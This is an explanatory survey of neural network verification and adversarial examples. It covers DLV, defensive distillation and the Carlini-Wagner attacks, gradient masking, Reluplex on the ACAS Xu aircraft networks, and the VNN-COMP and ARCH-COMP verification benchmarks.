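Huang and colleagues claimed that their framework is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists for the given region and family of manipulations. In a later survey, they repeated that the method is guaranteed to find any misclassification that exists, but conceded that its complexity is high.

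Goodfellow and Papernot objected in 2017 that DLV assumes only some of the hidden units matter for each input. The search could miss an adversarial example that works by changing one of the other units, so the system cannot give an absolute guarantee. The two had discussed the work with the DLV team, who thank them in the paper.

The original claim is defensible for the theory, because it is limited to a stated region and the condition it needs is stated in Theorem 2. Goodfellow and Papernot are right about the tool, and their objection could have gone further. Besides fixing most of the activations, DLV treats features as independent, follows only some paths and refines its steps approximately. Any of these shortcuts could make DLV miss an adversarial example.

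Other researchers' attempts to classify DLV in standard terms have been confusing. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, list it as an incomplete verifier because it discretises the search space. They describe incomplete verifiers as using an outer approximation of the possible outputs, which means that such verifiers never prove a false property. DLV, however, tests only a sample of points from inside the region, so it can report an unsafe region as safe.

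Liu and colleagues describe the original DLV as always complete, and as sound if the search tree is minimal. Huang and colleagues had described their layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete if the manipulations are minimal. Liu and colleagues use "sound" in its usual sense, while Huang and colleagues seem to call a search sound if the adversarial examples it reports are real, and complete if it misses none. Under either description, DLV's counterexamples can be trusted, and the reliability of its "safe" reports depends on minimality.

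DLV is unsound, in the usual sense, for local robustness unless its steps are minimal. Liu and colleagues' teaching version of DLV is sound but incomplete, so its behaviour is not evidence about the original.

Huang and colleagues concluded that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitively complex for larger images. They hoped parallel computing would help, and suggested looking for a symbolic version that could handle many points at once.

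### Successors: games and a testable condition

Members of the same group soon replaced minimality with a checkable condition. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) also stopped searching through the hidden layers. Their method runs the network without needing access to its weights. It treats the search as a two-player game. One player selects a visual feature of the image, found by a standard image-processing algorithm, and the other changes pixels within that feature. Monte Carlo tree search then looks for the sequence of moves that reaches the closest adversarial example.

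This attack was fast in practice. Wicker and colleagues tried it on the network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On average, changing about five of an image's 37,632 input values was enough to change the label, and each image took about 0.3 seconds. In one case, altering a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90 per cent confidence.

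For a proof, they proposed testing a grid of images with spacing τ, and used a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the network's confidence can change between grid points. Their condition was

τ ≤ 2ℓ/L.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence in the original label between any two inputs with different labels. Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together and have almost identical confidences, so ℓ has no positive lower bound. Wicker and colleagues suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which gives a positive number, but an estimate from a sample can't support a proof.

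Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, used the lead of the winning label at each grid point instead. If this lead is g, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the confidences in the winning label and its rival can change, then under L-infinity the spacing must satisfy

τ ≤ 2g/(L₁ + L₂)

at every grid point and for every rival label. No point in the region is more than τ/2 from the grid, so the lead cannot disappear between grid points.

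The same reasoning works for the scores of the toy network. A's score changes at a rate of at most 1 and B's at a rate of at most 5, so the condition is τ ≤ g/3. A spacing of 0.5 puts five grid points in the region from −1 to 1 around x* = 0. All five have the label A, and the smallest lead is 2, at x = −1. The condition therefore allows a spacing of up to 0.67, so five runs of the network prove that the whole region is safe. The region from −1.9 to 1.9 needs a finer grid because A leads by only 0.4 at x = 1.9. A spacing of 0.1 is small enough and requires 39 grid points. The grid has to get finer as the radius approaches rho, which is 2 here.

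The grid also gives an estimate of rho. If the condition holds, the true distance to the nearest adversarial example is between d − τ/2 and d, where d is the distance to the nearest one on the grid. The possible error is larger for other norms. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, it is 14τ under L2 and 392τ under L1.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five values for each of 784 pixels would make about 10^548 images. Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree of possible moves in their game has roughly 1000^20 nodes for small images such as MNIST digits, and 50000^100 for larger ImageNet photographs.

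They therefore bound the answer from both sides and improve the bounds until time runs out. Monte Carlo tree search finds adversarial examples, which give upper bounds on rho. For the lower bound they use A*, a search algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest sum of the distance covered so far and an estimate of the distance still to go. If the estimate is never too high, no adversarial example on the grid can be closer than the lowest sum among the positions not yet expanded. Subtracting the grid error then gives a radius within which the label cannot change.

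## Defensive distillation and why a failed attack is not a proof

Defensive distillation trains a classifier so that attacks find fewer adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced it and reported that it cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89 per cent to 0.45 per cent. Less than a year later, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported that the same attack, with small changes, succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images against a network with this defence.

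### Training on a network's own probabilities

The last step of most classifiers is a softmax, which turns the scores z_1, …, z_n into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used a version with an adjustable constant T, the temperature:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_n/T)).

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Raising T makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it towards zero gives nearly all the probability to the label with the highest score. The method has four steps:

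1. Train a network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Hinton and colleagues had developed distillation to transfer what a large network had learned into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted the second to be smoother, with smaller gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, so the team reasoned that smaller gradients would force an attacker to change an image more.

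They tested the idea with JSMA, the attack that uses a network's derivatives to choose a few pixels to change. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to turn each one into each of the nine other classes, making 900 attempts. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
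| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation made the gradients much smaller. Without it, 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient smaller than 10^−40. With distillation at a temperature of 100, 7,908 of them did.

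Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness, which they defined as the average smallest change that alters the label. This is the average of rho, with distance measured as the number of input values changed (often called L0). They could not compute the smallest change, so they used the number of values that JSMA changed. On MNIST, this average rose from 1.55 per cent of the image to as much as 14.08 per cent. But JSMA had to stop at 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29 per cent. The new average was so close to this limit that most of the counts in it probably came from attacks that reached the limit and failed.

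The team warned that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were approximately optimal against any network and an attacker who knew about distillation had no clear way to exploit that knowledge. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

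### The same networks under stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner's first attack modified JSMA in three ways, most importantly by dividing the scores by T before applying the softmax. Against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, it changed an average of 36.4 pixels per image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded only 86 per cent of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

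A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. To turn an image x into the label t, they look for an image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′), where g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), 0 ).

Here d is the distance, c is a constant, and g is how far the target label's score is below the leading label's. g reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The structure is the same as in the 2013 search, but g uses the scores directly, without the softmax.

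All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation. The table gives the average distances when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

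When Carlini and Wagner kept only the easiest of the nine target labels for each image, the L0 attack changed an average of 10 pixels on the distilled MNIST network. That is 1.3 per cent of the image, which implies about a tenth of the robustness estimated with JSMA. The two teams trained separate networks and used different test images, but these differences could hardly account for a tenfold gap.

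Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is a fair summary for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity distances by about 80 per cent. Even so, the higher L2 distance of 0.60 averages less than three grey levels (out of 255) per colour value, so the defended network still failed on changes that people would struggle to see.

They also repeated the temperature experiment, and JSMA's success rate again fell quickly as the temperature rose. With the new L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, practically zero. Raising the temperature had made JSMA less effective without making the network more robust.

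### How a defence can hide the gradient

Papernot and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect smoother networks. Differentiating the softmax gives the rate at which the probability of label i changes with pixel j:

∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j).

For fixed scores, a higher temperature makes this smaller. But during training, the second network has to match given probabilities after dividing its scores by T, so it learns scores about T times as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation, and to 482 at a temperature of 100.

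When the temperature returns to 1, these huge scores are no longer scaled down, so one probability is almost exactly 1 and the rest are almost 0. Every term in the sum multiplies the probabilities of two different labels (the term for l = i is zero), so every term is close to zero. 32-bit arithmetic often rounds the result to exactly zero, and an attack that relies on these derivatives then cannot tell how to change the input.

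None of this moves the boundary between labels. The label is the one with the highest score, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which is highest. In the toy network at x* = 0, A leads B by 3, so the ordinary softmax gives B a probability of about 0.05. Multiplying both scores by 100 increases the lead to 300. B's probability falls to about 10^−130, which a 32-bit number cannot represent, and the gradient disappears. But the label still changes at x = 2, and rho is still 2.

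A complete verifier would give the same answer for both versions of the toy network. It searches for an input where B scores at least as high as A, and multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which inputs satisfy that condition. An attacker who knows the weights can undo the scaling by dividing the scores by 100, which is essentially what Carlini and Wagner did.

Some attacks on distilled networks failed for reasons other than vanishing probabilities. A version of JSMA that used the scores instead of the probabilities also failed, because it gave changes in a very unlikely label's score as much weight as changes in the most likely label's score. It would skip a pixel if changing it raised the target's score by 10 but the least likely label's score by 15. Larger scores made it skip pixels this way more often. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided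 the scores by T, and they could not explain why.

The general name for this problem is gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, illustrate it with a classifier that reports only its most likely label, such as "airplane", and no probabilities. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Yet the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled when it also reported probabilities.

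An attacker can get around a missing gradient by training a separate, smooth network, finding adversarial examples against it, and trying them on the defended network. Carlini and Wagner did this with an ordinary MNIST network. They required the wrong label to lead by a margin κ, because confidently misclassified images transfer more often. Nearly all examples transferred to a second ordinary network once κ reached about 20, but a distilled network required a κ of 40, so distillation made transfer harder without preventing it.

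Goodfellow and Papernot report that adversarial training can also mask gradients, at least when it uses one-step examples, which take little compute to generate. An example transferred from another model then often succeeds where a direct attack fails. Gradient masking may partly explain why the maxout network of 2014 did so much better against the fast gradient sign method after training on examples from that method.

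Papernot, the first author of the distillation paper, was thus among those who publicly explained what had gone wrong with the defense. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) likewise accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes defences that disturb the gradient in other ways. Some include steps with no usable derivative. Some randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient varies between runs. Others repeatedly feed the output of one evaluation into another, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed an attack technique for each kind. They circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018.

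### “There exists” and “for all”

A successful attack proves a statement of the form

there exists x in the epsilon-ball around x* with label(x) ≠ label(x*).

Local robustness means that the ball contains no adversarial example, which is a claim about every x in the ball. A failed attack shows only that the network correctly labels the inputs the attack tried.

Goodfellow and Papernot put this in terms of bounds in their 2017 article on verification and testing. If testing finds n inputs that cause failure, then n is a lower bound on the number of such inputs, but security requires an upper bound. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who made the same point about software: “testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs.”

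Testing every input is infeasible even in a tiny ball. Up to 3^784 images, or about 10^374, differ from a given MNIST digit by at most one grey level per pixel. A computer testing a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

Attacks search selectively, and a selective search can miss counterexamples in a consistent way. On the earlier toy network with epsilon = 2.5, the fast gradient sign method steps left to −2.5 and misses the counterexamples on the right, such as 2.25. Taking many small steps instead of one large step doesn't help, because A's lead shrinks steadily all the way to −2.5, so every step goes left.

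Random starting points do help here. An attack that starts anywhere above 1 moves right and succeeds, and those points make up 30 per cent of the interval, so ten random starts would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time. But in an image with hundreds of dimensions, the starting points that lead to an adversarial example may be a tiny share of the ball, and the attacker doesn't know how large that share is.

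Random testing can put an upper bound on how common adversarial examples are. If 3,000 random points in the ball all have the right label, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one point in 1,000 has a wrong one. But this doesn't rule out adversarial examples, and an attacker needs only one. The noise experiments of 2013 had already shown how rare they can be, since random noise caused no errors in networks that a directed search could make fail on every image.

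### What attacks are good for

Attacks are useful even though they can't replace proofs. Each successful attack gives a valid upper bound on rho, and attacks work on networks much too large for exact methods. At the time, complete verifiers could handle a few hundred neurons, but Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks on Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They could give a photograph any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value, and no attack took longer than a few minutes.

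Carlini and Wagner describe proving a lower bound as the sound approach but a substantially harder one, and say that every attempt had needed approximations. They cite Bastani and colleagues and DLV as examples, though neither method's reported results give a lower bound.

Attacks have also been the main way of finding out that defences don't work. Besides the seven defences from ICLR 2018, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten adversarial-example detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded and thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that all failed in a later evaluation. The evaluators chose which defences to examine, so these figures are not a failure rate for defences in general. They do suggest that passing its designers' own tests is weak evidence that a new defence works.

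The evaluations that exposed these failures used adaptive attacks, which are designed for one defence with full knowledge of how it works. When such an attack fails, it is stronger evidence of robustness, especially if the evaluators can explain why earlier attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner recommend looking for that explanation, since JSMA had failed on distilled networks for superficial reasons. They also recommend trying adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network. If these succeed where a direct attack fails, the direct attack was too weak, because it had full access to the defended network and still missed an adversarial example that exists.

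Another check, which needs no second network, is to run the attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack can then turn any image into a picture of something else, so it should always succeed eventually. If it doesn't, the search has broken down, and we can't conclude anything about the network from the attack's failure at a small radius.

Repeated failures to break a defence with adaptive attacks can become strong evidence that it is robust. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent was among the strongest defences in the 2018 evaluation, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as empirically robust eight years later. It scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and does not protect against kinds of change left out of training. But many people have had the motive and time to try to break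 it, which was not true of defensive distillation in 2015.

Standard attacks still give misleading results on newer defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines image classifiers with extra "dummy" classes. An ordinary attack tries to make any other class score higher than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to raise. The attack stops once a dummy outscores the correct class, although the defence treats this outcome as harmless, so it doesn't search for an input that the whole system would get wrong. As a result, even AutoAttack, a widely used collection of automated attacks, severely overestimates the robustness of these classifiers.

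This failure occurs even though the attack has a clear gradient to follow. The attack optimizes for the wrong outcome because its criterion for success differs from the defender's criterion for failure. A verifier would need the same care, since someone has to specify which outputs count as a change of label.

The same mistake has reappeared in privacy research. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a network's training images, and some defences work by changing the gradients that these attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept evaluating such defences with fixed attacks and settings, so a defence could appear to protect privacy when the evaluation had merely failed. Its remedy is also to test each defence with attacks adapted to it.

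### Measuring attacks against exact minima

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can show how far off a good attack is. In the experiment described earlier, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find the true nearest adversarial examples for a tiny MNIST network. The distances found by Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average within about 12 per cent of the true minimum distances.

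They then repeated the experiment on a second copy of the network, adversarially trained with projected gradient descent. Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 pairs of image and target label.

| Network | Average distance found by the attack | Average exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The average exact minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this an increase of 423 per cent, but it is an increase of 323 per cent.) No future attack can undo this improvement for these images and this norm, because the verifier has ruled out any closer adversarial example. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

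The attack alone would have led to almost the same verdict, since the distances it found rose by a factor of 4.3. That verdict would have been right because the attack's error was about the same on both networks. With JSMA and distillation, the attack's error grew enormously on the defended network, and the growth looked like robustness. A comparison between two networks can still be correct when the attack is imprecise, provided that the defence doesn't make the attack less precise.

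The 12 per cent figure may not hold more widely, because the networks were tiny and the team used only ten images. Reluplex also timed out on 52 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network, so nobody knows how far off the attack was in those cases. Even among the finished searches, some gaps were much larger. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were 21 to 47 per cent below the attack's distances.

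Carlini and colleagues found that a small step towards the true nearest adversarial example was enough to lead gradient descent towards it, but taking random steps first made little difference. Random starts, which make the attack succeed on the toy network, are therefore not reliable even on a very small image classifier.

Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 searches on the adversarially trained network, compared with 38 on the ordinary one, although the distances were larger and the team had expected the searches to take longer. They checked whether the retrained network's ReLUs switched on and off less often but found no significant difference, and the result remains unexplained.

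Carlini and colleagues suggest using verifiers in this way to test defences not designed with proofs in mind. They expect that a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset will probably not work on a small one either, and a verifier can expose the failure there. But a defence that works on a small network may still fail at a larger scale.

Verifiers that give only a lower bound on rho can have the opposite problem and greatly underestimate it. Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier that was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex under L-infinity, and used it to compare exact minima on MNIST with the lower bounds from several incomplete methods. The gap was significant in every case and grew with network depth.

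For large networks, the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example still mostly can't be computed, and there can be a wide range of distances at which nobody knows whether one exists. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, is one of the few methods that provide guarantees for large classifiers. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the radii it certifies are typically smaller than changes a person would not notice.

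## What verifiers were asked to prove after 2016

If the discovery of adversarial examples redirected neural network verification, researchers should have begun using verifiers to prove different kinds of properties. Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, is a useful case because Katz and colleagues used it to check both safety properties and local robustness on the same aircraft networks.

### Two sets of queries on one aircraft system

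ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

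Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and could misbehave between the tested points. They wrote ten safety properties, of which these two are typical:

- If the intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether.
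- If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network advises either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the one network tested does neither.

The ten properties produced 171 queries, because some applied to dozens of networks. Reluplex returned 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and timed out on five queries. All but one of the counterexamples violated the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Recognising that the specification was at fault therefore required knowledge of the system.

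To test local robustness, Katz and colleagues picked five arbitrary input points for one of the networks and checked whether the advisory could change within each of five L-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Reluplex proved that it could not in 19 of the 25 cases and found counterexamples in the other 6. Three of the points were robust at every radius. The other two were robust at 0.01 and 0.025, but not at 0.05 or above.

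The counterexample for the "weak left" property is more informative than those from the local robustness queries. It showed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. A change of advisory within 0.05 of an arbitrary point may not be a fault, since the advice has to change somewhere. Katz and colleagues therefore say that people will have to set the acceptable radius separately for each point.

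However, robustness queries took about 22 minutes each on average, compared with 88 minutes for the safety queries that finished. The time depended heavily on the size of the region being checked. For one point, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the time from four hours to six seconds.

The paper also uses adversarial examples to argue for verifying the aircraft networks. Its introduction cites their discovery in 2013 as evidence that networks can react wrongly to slight input changes, and concludes that safety-critical uses urgently need formal guarantees. The discovery strengthened the case for verifying a controller and added local robustness to the properties to check, but most of the queries that followed were still about safety.

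### One neighbourhood or every input

Katz, Barrett and colleagues explained in a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), that robustness was attractive to verify because it is desirable for every network, so engineers need not write a new property for each system.

They saw two drawbacks in local robustness. A proof at one point need not carry over to points that nobody has checked, and someone must choose a radius for every point. An input near the proper boundary between two labels should be allowed a much smaller radius than one far from it. They therefore also defined global robustness over a whole input region D:

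for all x₁ and x₂ in D with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, and for every label ℓ, |C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| < ε.

C(x, ℓ) is the network's score for label ℓ. The definition limits how much the scores can change between nearby inputs but does not require the labels to match. On the toy network from the first section, requiring nearby inputs to share a label would fail at every δ above zero, because 1.99 and 2.01 lie on opposite sides of a boundary, and so do pairs even closer together. The limit on scores can hold, because no score on that network changes at a rate above 5. With δ = 0.1, each label's score differs by at most 0.5 between the two inputs, so the property is true for ε = 0.6.

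To check global robustness, Reluplex has to examine two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The region D is also much larger than the small ball used for local robustness, so fewer ReLUs stay in one state across it. Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

For the time being, the team recommended a compromise: fix one input, as in local robustness, but limit how much the network's scores can change instead of requiring the label to stay the same. They tested this on an ACAS Xu network at five points, with input changes of up to δ = 0.018. Three points passed with a score limit of ε = 0.01, four with 0.02, and all five with 0.03. The last proof for the most difficult point took more than ten hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on five.

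*CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifying vision systems with simulators, states that verifying global robustness is intractable and that all work had therefore focused on local robustness. This is an exaggeration, since some work in 2017 had addressed global robustness on small networks. Global methods have continued to develop, but *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) still describes local robustness as the popular property, and criticises it for covering only one neighbourhood at a time. Adversarial examples can explain the interest in both kinds of robustness, but computing time explains much of the preference for local robustness.

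### What the competition benchmarks ask

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, publishes a list of the problems that researchers want verifiers to solve. In the first edition, in 2020, most benchmarks were image classifiers, mainly for MNIST and some for CIFAR. The exception, according to the VNN-COMP repository, was the ACAS Xu networks, which had defined relationships between inputs and outputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* reports that six tools submitted results for the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

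*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the competition's specifications became more complex every year and that companies submitted some of them. The 2024 edition had 20 benchmarks (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024), and the 2025 edition had 25 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

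The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues include the proposers' descriptions of 23, and the table sorts these by what the verifier has to prove. An instance is one query, with its own network, property and time limit.

| What the verifier has to prove | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier keeps the right label under small pixel changes | 7 | 903 | 25% |
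| An image classifier keeps the right label under a shear or a camera movement | 2 | 172 | 5% |
| An object detector still finds the object | 1 | 72 | 2% |
| A text classifier keeps the right label when the wording changes | 1 | 1,080 | 30% |
| A controller gives acceptable outputs or keeps a system safe or stable | 4 | 338 | 9% |
| Outputs stay within limits in other applications | 4 | 346 | 10% |
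| Artificial problems, mostly for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 | 5% |
| A mixture taken from older benchmarks | 1 | 120 | 3% |
| No description published | 7 | 395 | 11% |

Local robustness of image classifiers, in the sense used since 2013, accounts for a quarter of the instances, 23 per cent of the benchmarks and 25 per cent of the total time allowed.

The share of robustness in a broader sense depends on whether one counts instances or benchmarks. The first four rows contain 62 per cent of the instances but only 37 per cent of the benchmarks. Most of the difference comes from the text benchmark, safeNLP, which allows 20 seconds per instance and so fits 1,080 instances into six hours. The benchmark for VGG16, a very large image classifier, has the same six hours but only 18 instances. In safeNLP, the verifier has to show that a small network gives one label to every point in a box containing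 the numerical representations of many rewordings of one sentence. The aim is still to protect a label from harmless changes, although the box is not an epsilon-ball around a picture.

The undescribed benchmarks could change the shares slightly. Three of them, with 150 instances, have names that refer to adaptive cruise control or ACAS Xu, so the share for controllers is probably closer to 13 per cent than 9.

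The share of image-robustness benchmarks fell from "most" in 2020 to about a quarter in 2026 as new kinds of problem joined a growing list, so interest in image robustness may not have declined. Several proposers of the new problems said they were responding to an imbalance in research. The safeNLP team pointed to considerable research on computer vision and little on language. The proposers of the shear benchmark wrote that researchers study artificial perturbations, such as those bounded by a norm, more often than changes that occur in the real world.

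The property to be proved also depends on who proposes the benchmark. Members of teams with a verifier in the 2026 competition proposed six of the seven benchmarks in the first row, with 858 of the 903 instances. They also proposed some of the control problems, but local robustness is especially convenient because it is so easy to specify. Proposers with their own application tend to ask for more specific properties. Collins Aerospace wants to verify that a network estimating the remaining life of an aircraft component responds in the right direction when its inputs shift and gives values in an expected range under stated conditions. A group working on power grids wants to know whether a network's proposed settings could seriously violate limits on power flow or voltage.

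The competition's file format also made some properties easier to specify than others. Until a new version in 2026, it could not directly express properties that involve two runs of the same network, such as global robustness. Proposers could sometimes work around such limits by building extra parts into the network, as the power-grid group did to measure violations.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

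VNN-COMP mostly covers networks on their own. When a network acts as a controller, each output changes the state of the system it controls, and so affects the network's next input. The neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP, a separate friendly competition, covers these closed loops. It began in 2019 (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), and its eighth round took place in 2026.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 problems, including one in which a network sets a car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car in front slows down suddenly, and the verifier must prove that the gap never falls below a safe distance in the next five seconds. The proof must cover about 50 consecutive decisions, for every combination of starting positions and speeds in given ranges. CORA, one of the four tools in the 2026 round, proved this in about three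 seconds.

Another ARCH-COMP problem shows how a closed-loop property differs from those of 2017. Reluplex proved facts about which advisory an ACAS Xu network gives, and Katz and colleagues left for later whether following the advice prevents a collision. The problem is to check this for VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of ten one-second steps. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proves safety for two of four initial climb rates and finds a violation for the other two. If the pilot always makes the worst choice, CORA proves safety for only one.

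The list also includes the cart-and-pole problem that an earlier team studied in 2015. The 2026 version requires the controller to settle the pole within eight seconds and then hold it almost perfectly upright for two more. CORA proved this in just under four minutes, after reducing each range of starting states to 40 per cent of its original width.

CORA proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in seven and left two open. One of the open instances involves a spacecraft-docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which is tiny compared with image classifiers. CORA encloses the possible states in a set that is slightly too large. On this problem, the set grew far too large over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable.

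Work on controllers therefore continued and grew much more ambitious than the range checks of 2010, but it seems to have attracted fewer people. Four tools took part in the ARCH-COMP category in 2026, compared with 13 in VNN-COMP, and *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes a year with five tools as the one with the most interest. Some control problems have also moved into VNN-COMP. The cersyve benchmark combines a controller, the physics it acts on and a safety test into one large network, which an ordinary verifier can examine.

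Ideas from robustness research have also been applied to neural network controllers. One ARCH-COMP problem has two controllers for the same robot, one trained in the standard way and the other with a form of adversarial training that uses whole sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Did adversarial examples cause the change?

Researchers' stated motives support the claim. Both main 2016 papers start from adversarial examples. Bastani and colleagues wanted to measure how far away the nearest one is, and the DLV team presented the instability of image classifiers as a safety problem. In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed robustness among the properties they had proved and cited Bastani and colleagues for it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also credits adversarial examples with motivating a massive body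 of research on deciding whether models are robust.

A citation in an introduction is weak evidence of influence, because authors often cite a famous problem to show that their work matters. Sasaki and colleagues, for example, cite the 2013 discovery early in their report and then turn to pendulums and spacecraft. The form of the property being verified is better evidence, because a counterexample to local robustness is an adversarial example, while a car that follows too closely is a failure whether or not an adversarial example is involved. The 2016 papers took over the 2013 question almost unchanged.

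Several other developments happened at around the same time, and each explains part of what followed.

Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, verifiers could use exact methods instead of approximating curved activation functions, as they had in 2010. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* attributes the progress to this structure and to ideas from formal methods such as SMT. ReLUs made verification more practical, and small neighbourhoods were the easiest place to apply it. But ReLUs helped with the aircraft safety properties as well as with robustness, so they do not explain why researchers chose to verify that a network's labels stay the same.

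Few people would have cared how image classifiers fail if the classifiers had not become accurate. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, only about a year before researchers discovered adversarial examples, so timing cannot separate the effects of the two. But success in vision does not by itself explain why researchers began with small pixel changes, since shears and camera movements are easier to connect with real use. They chose small pixel changes because these had already fooled networks.

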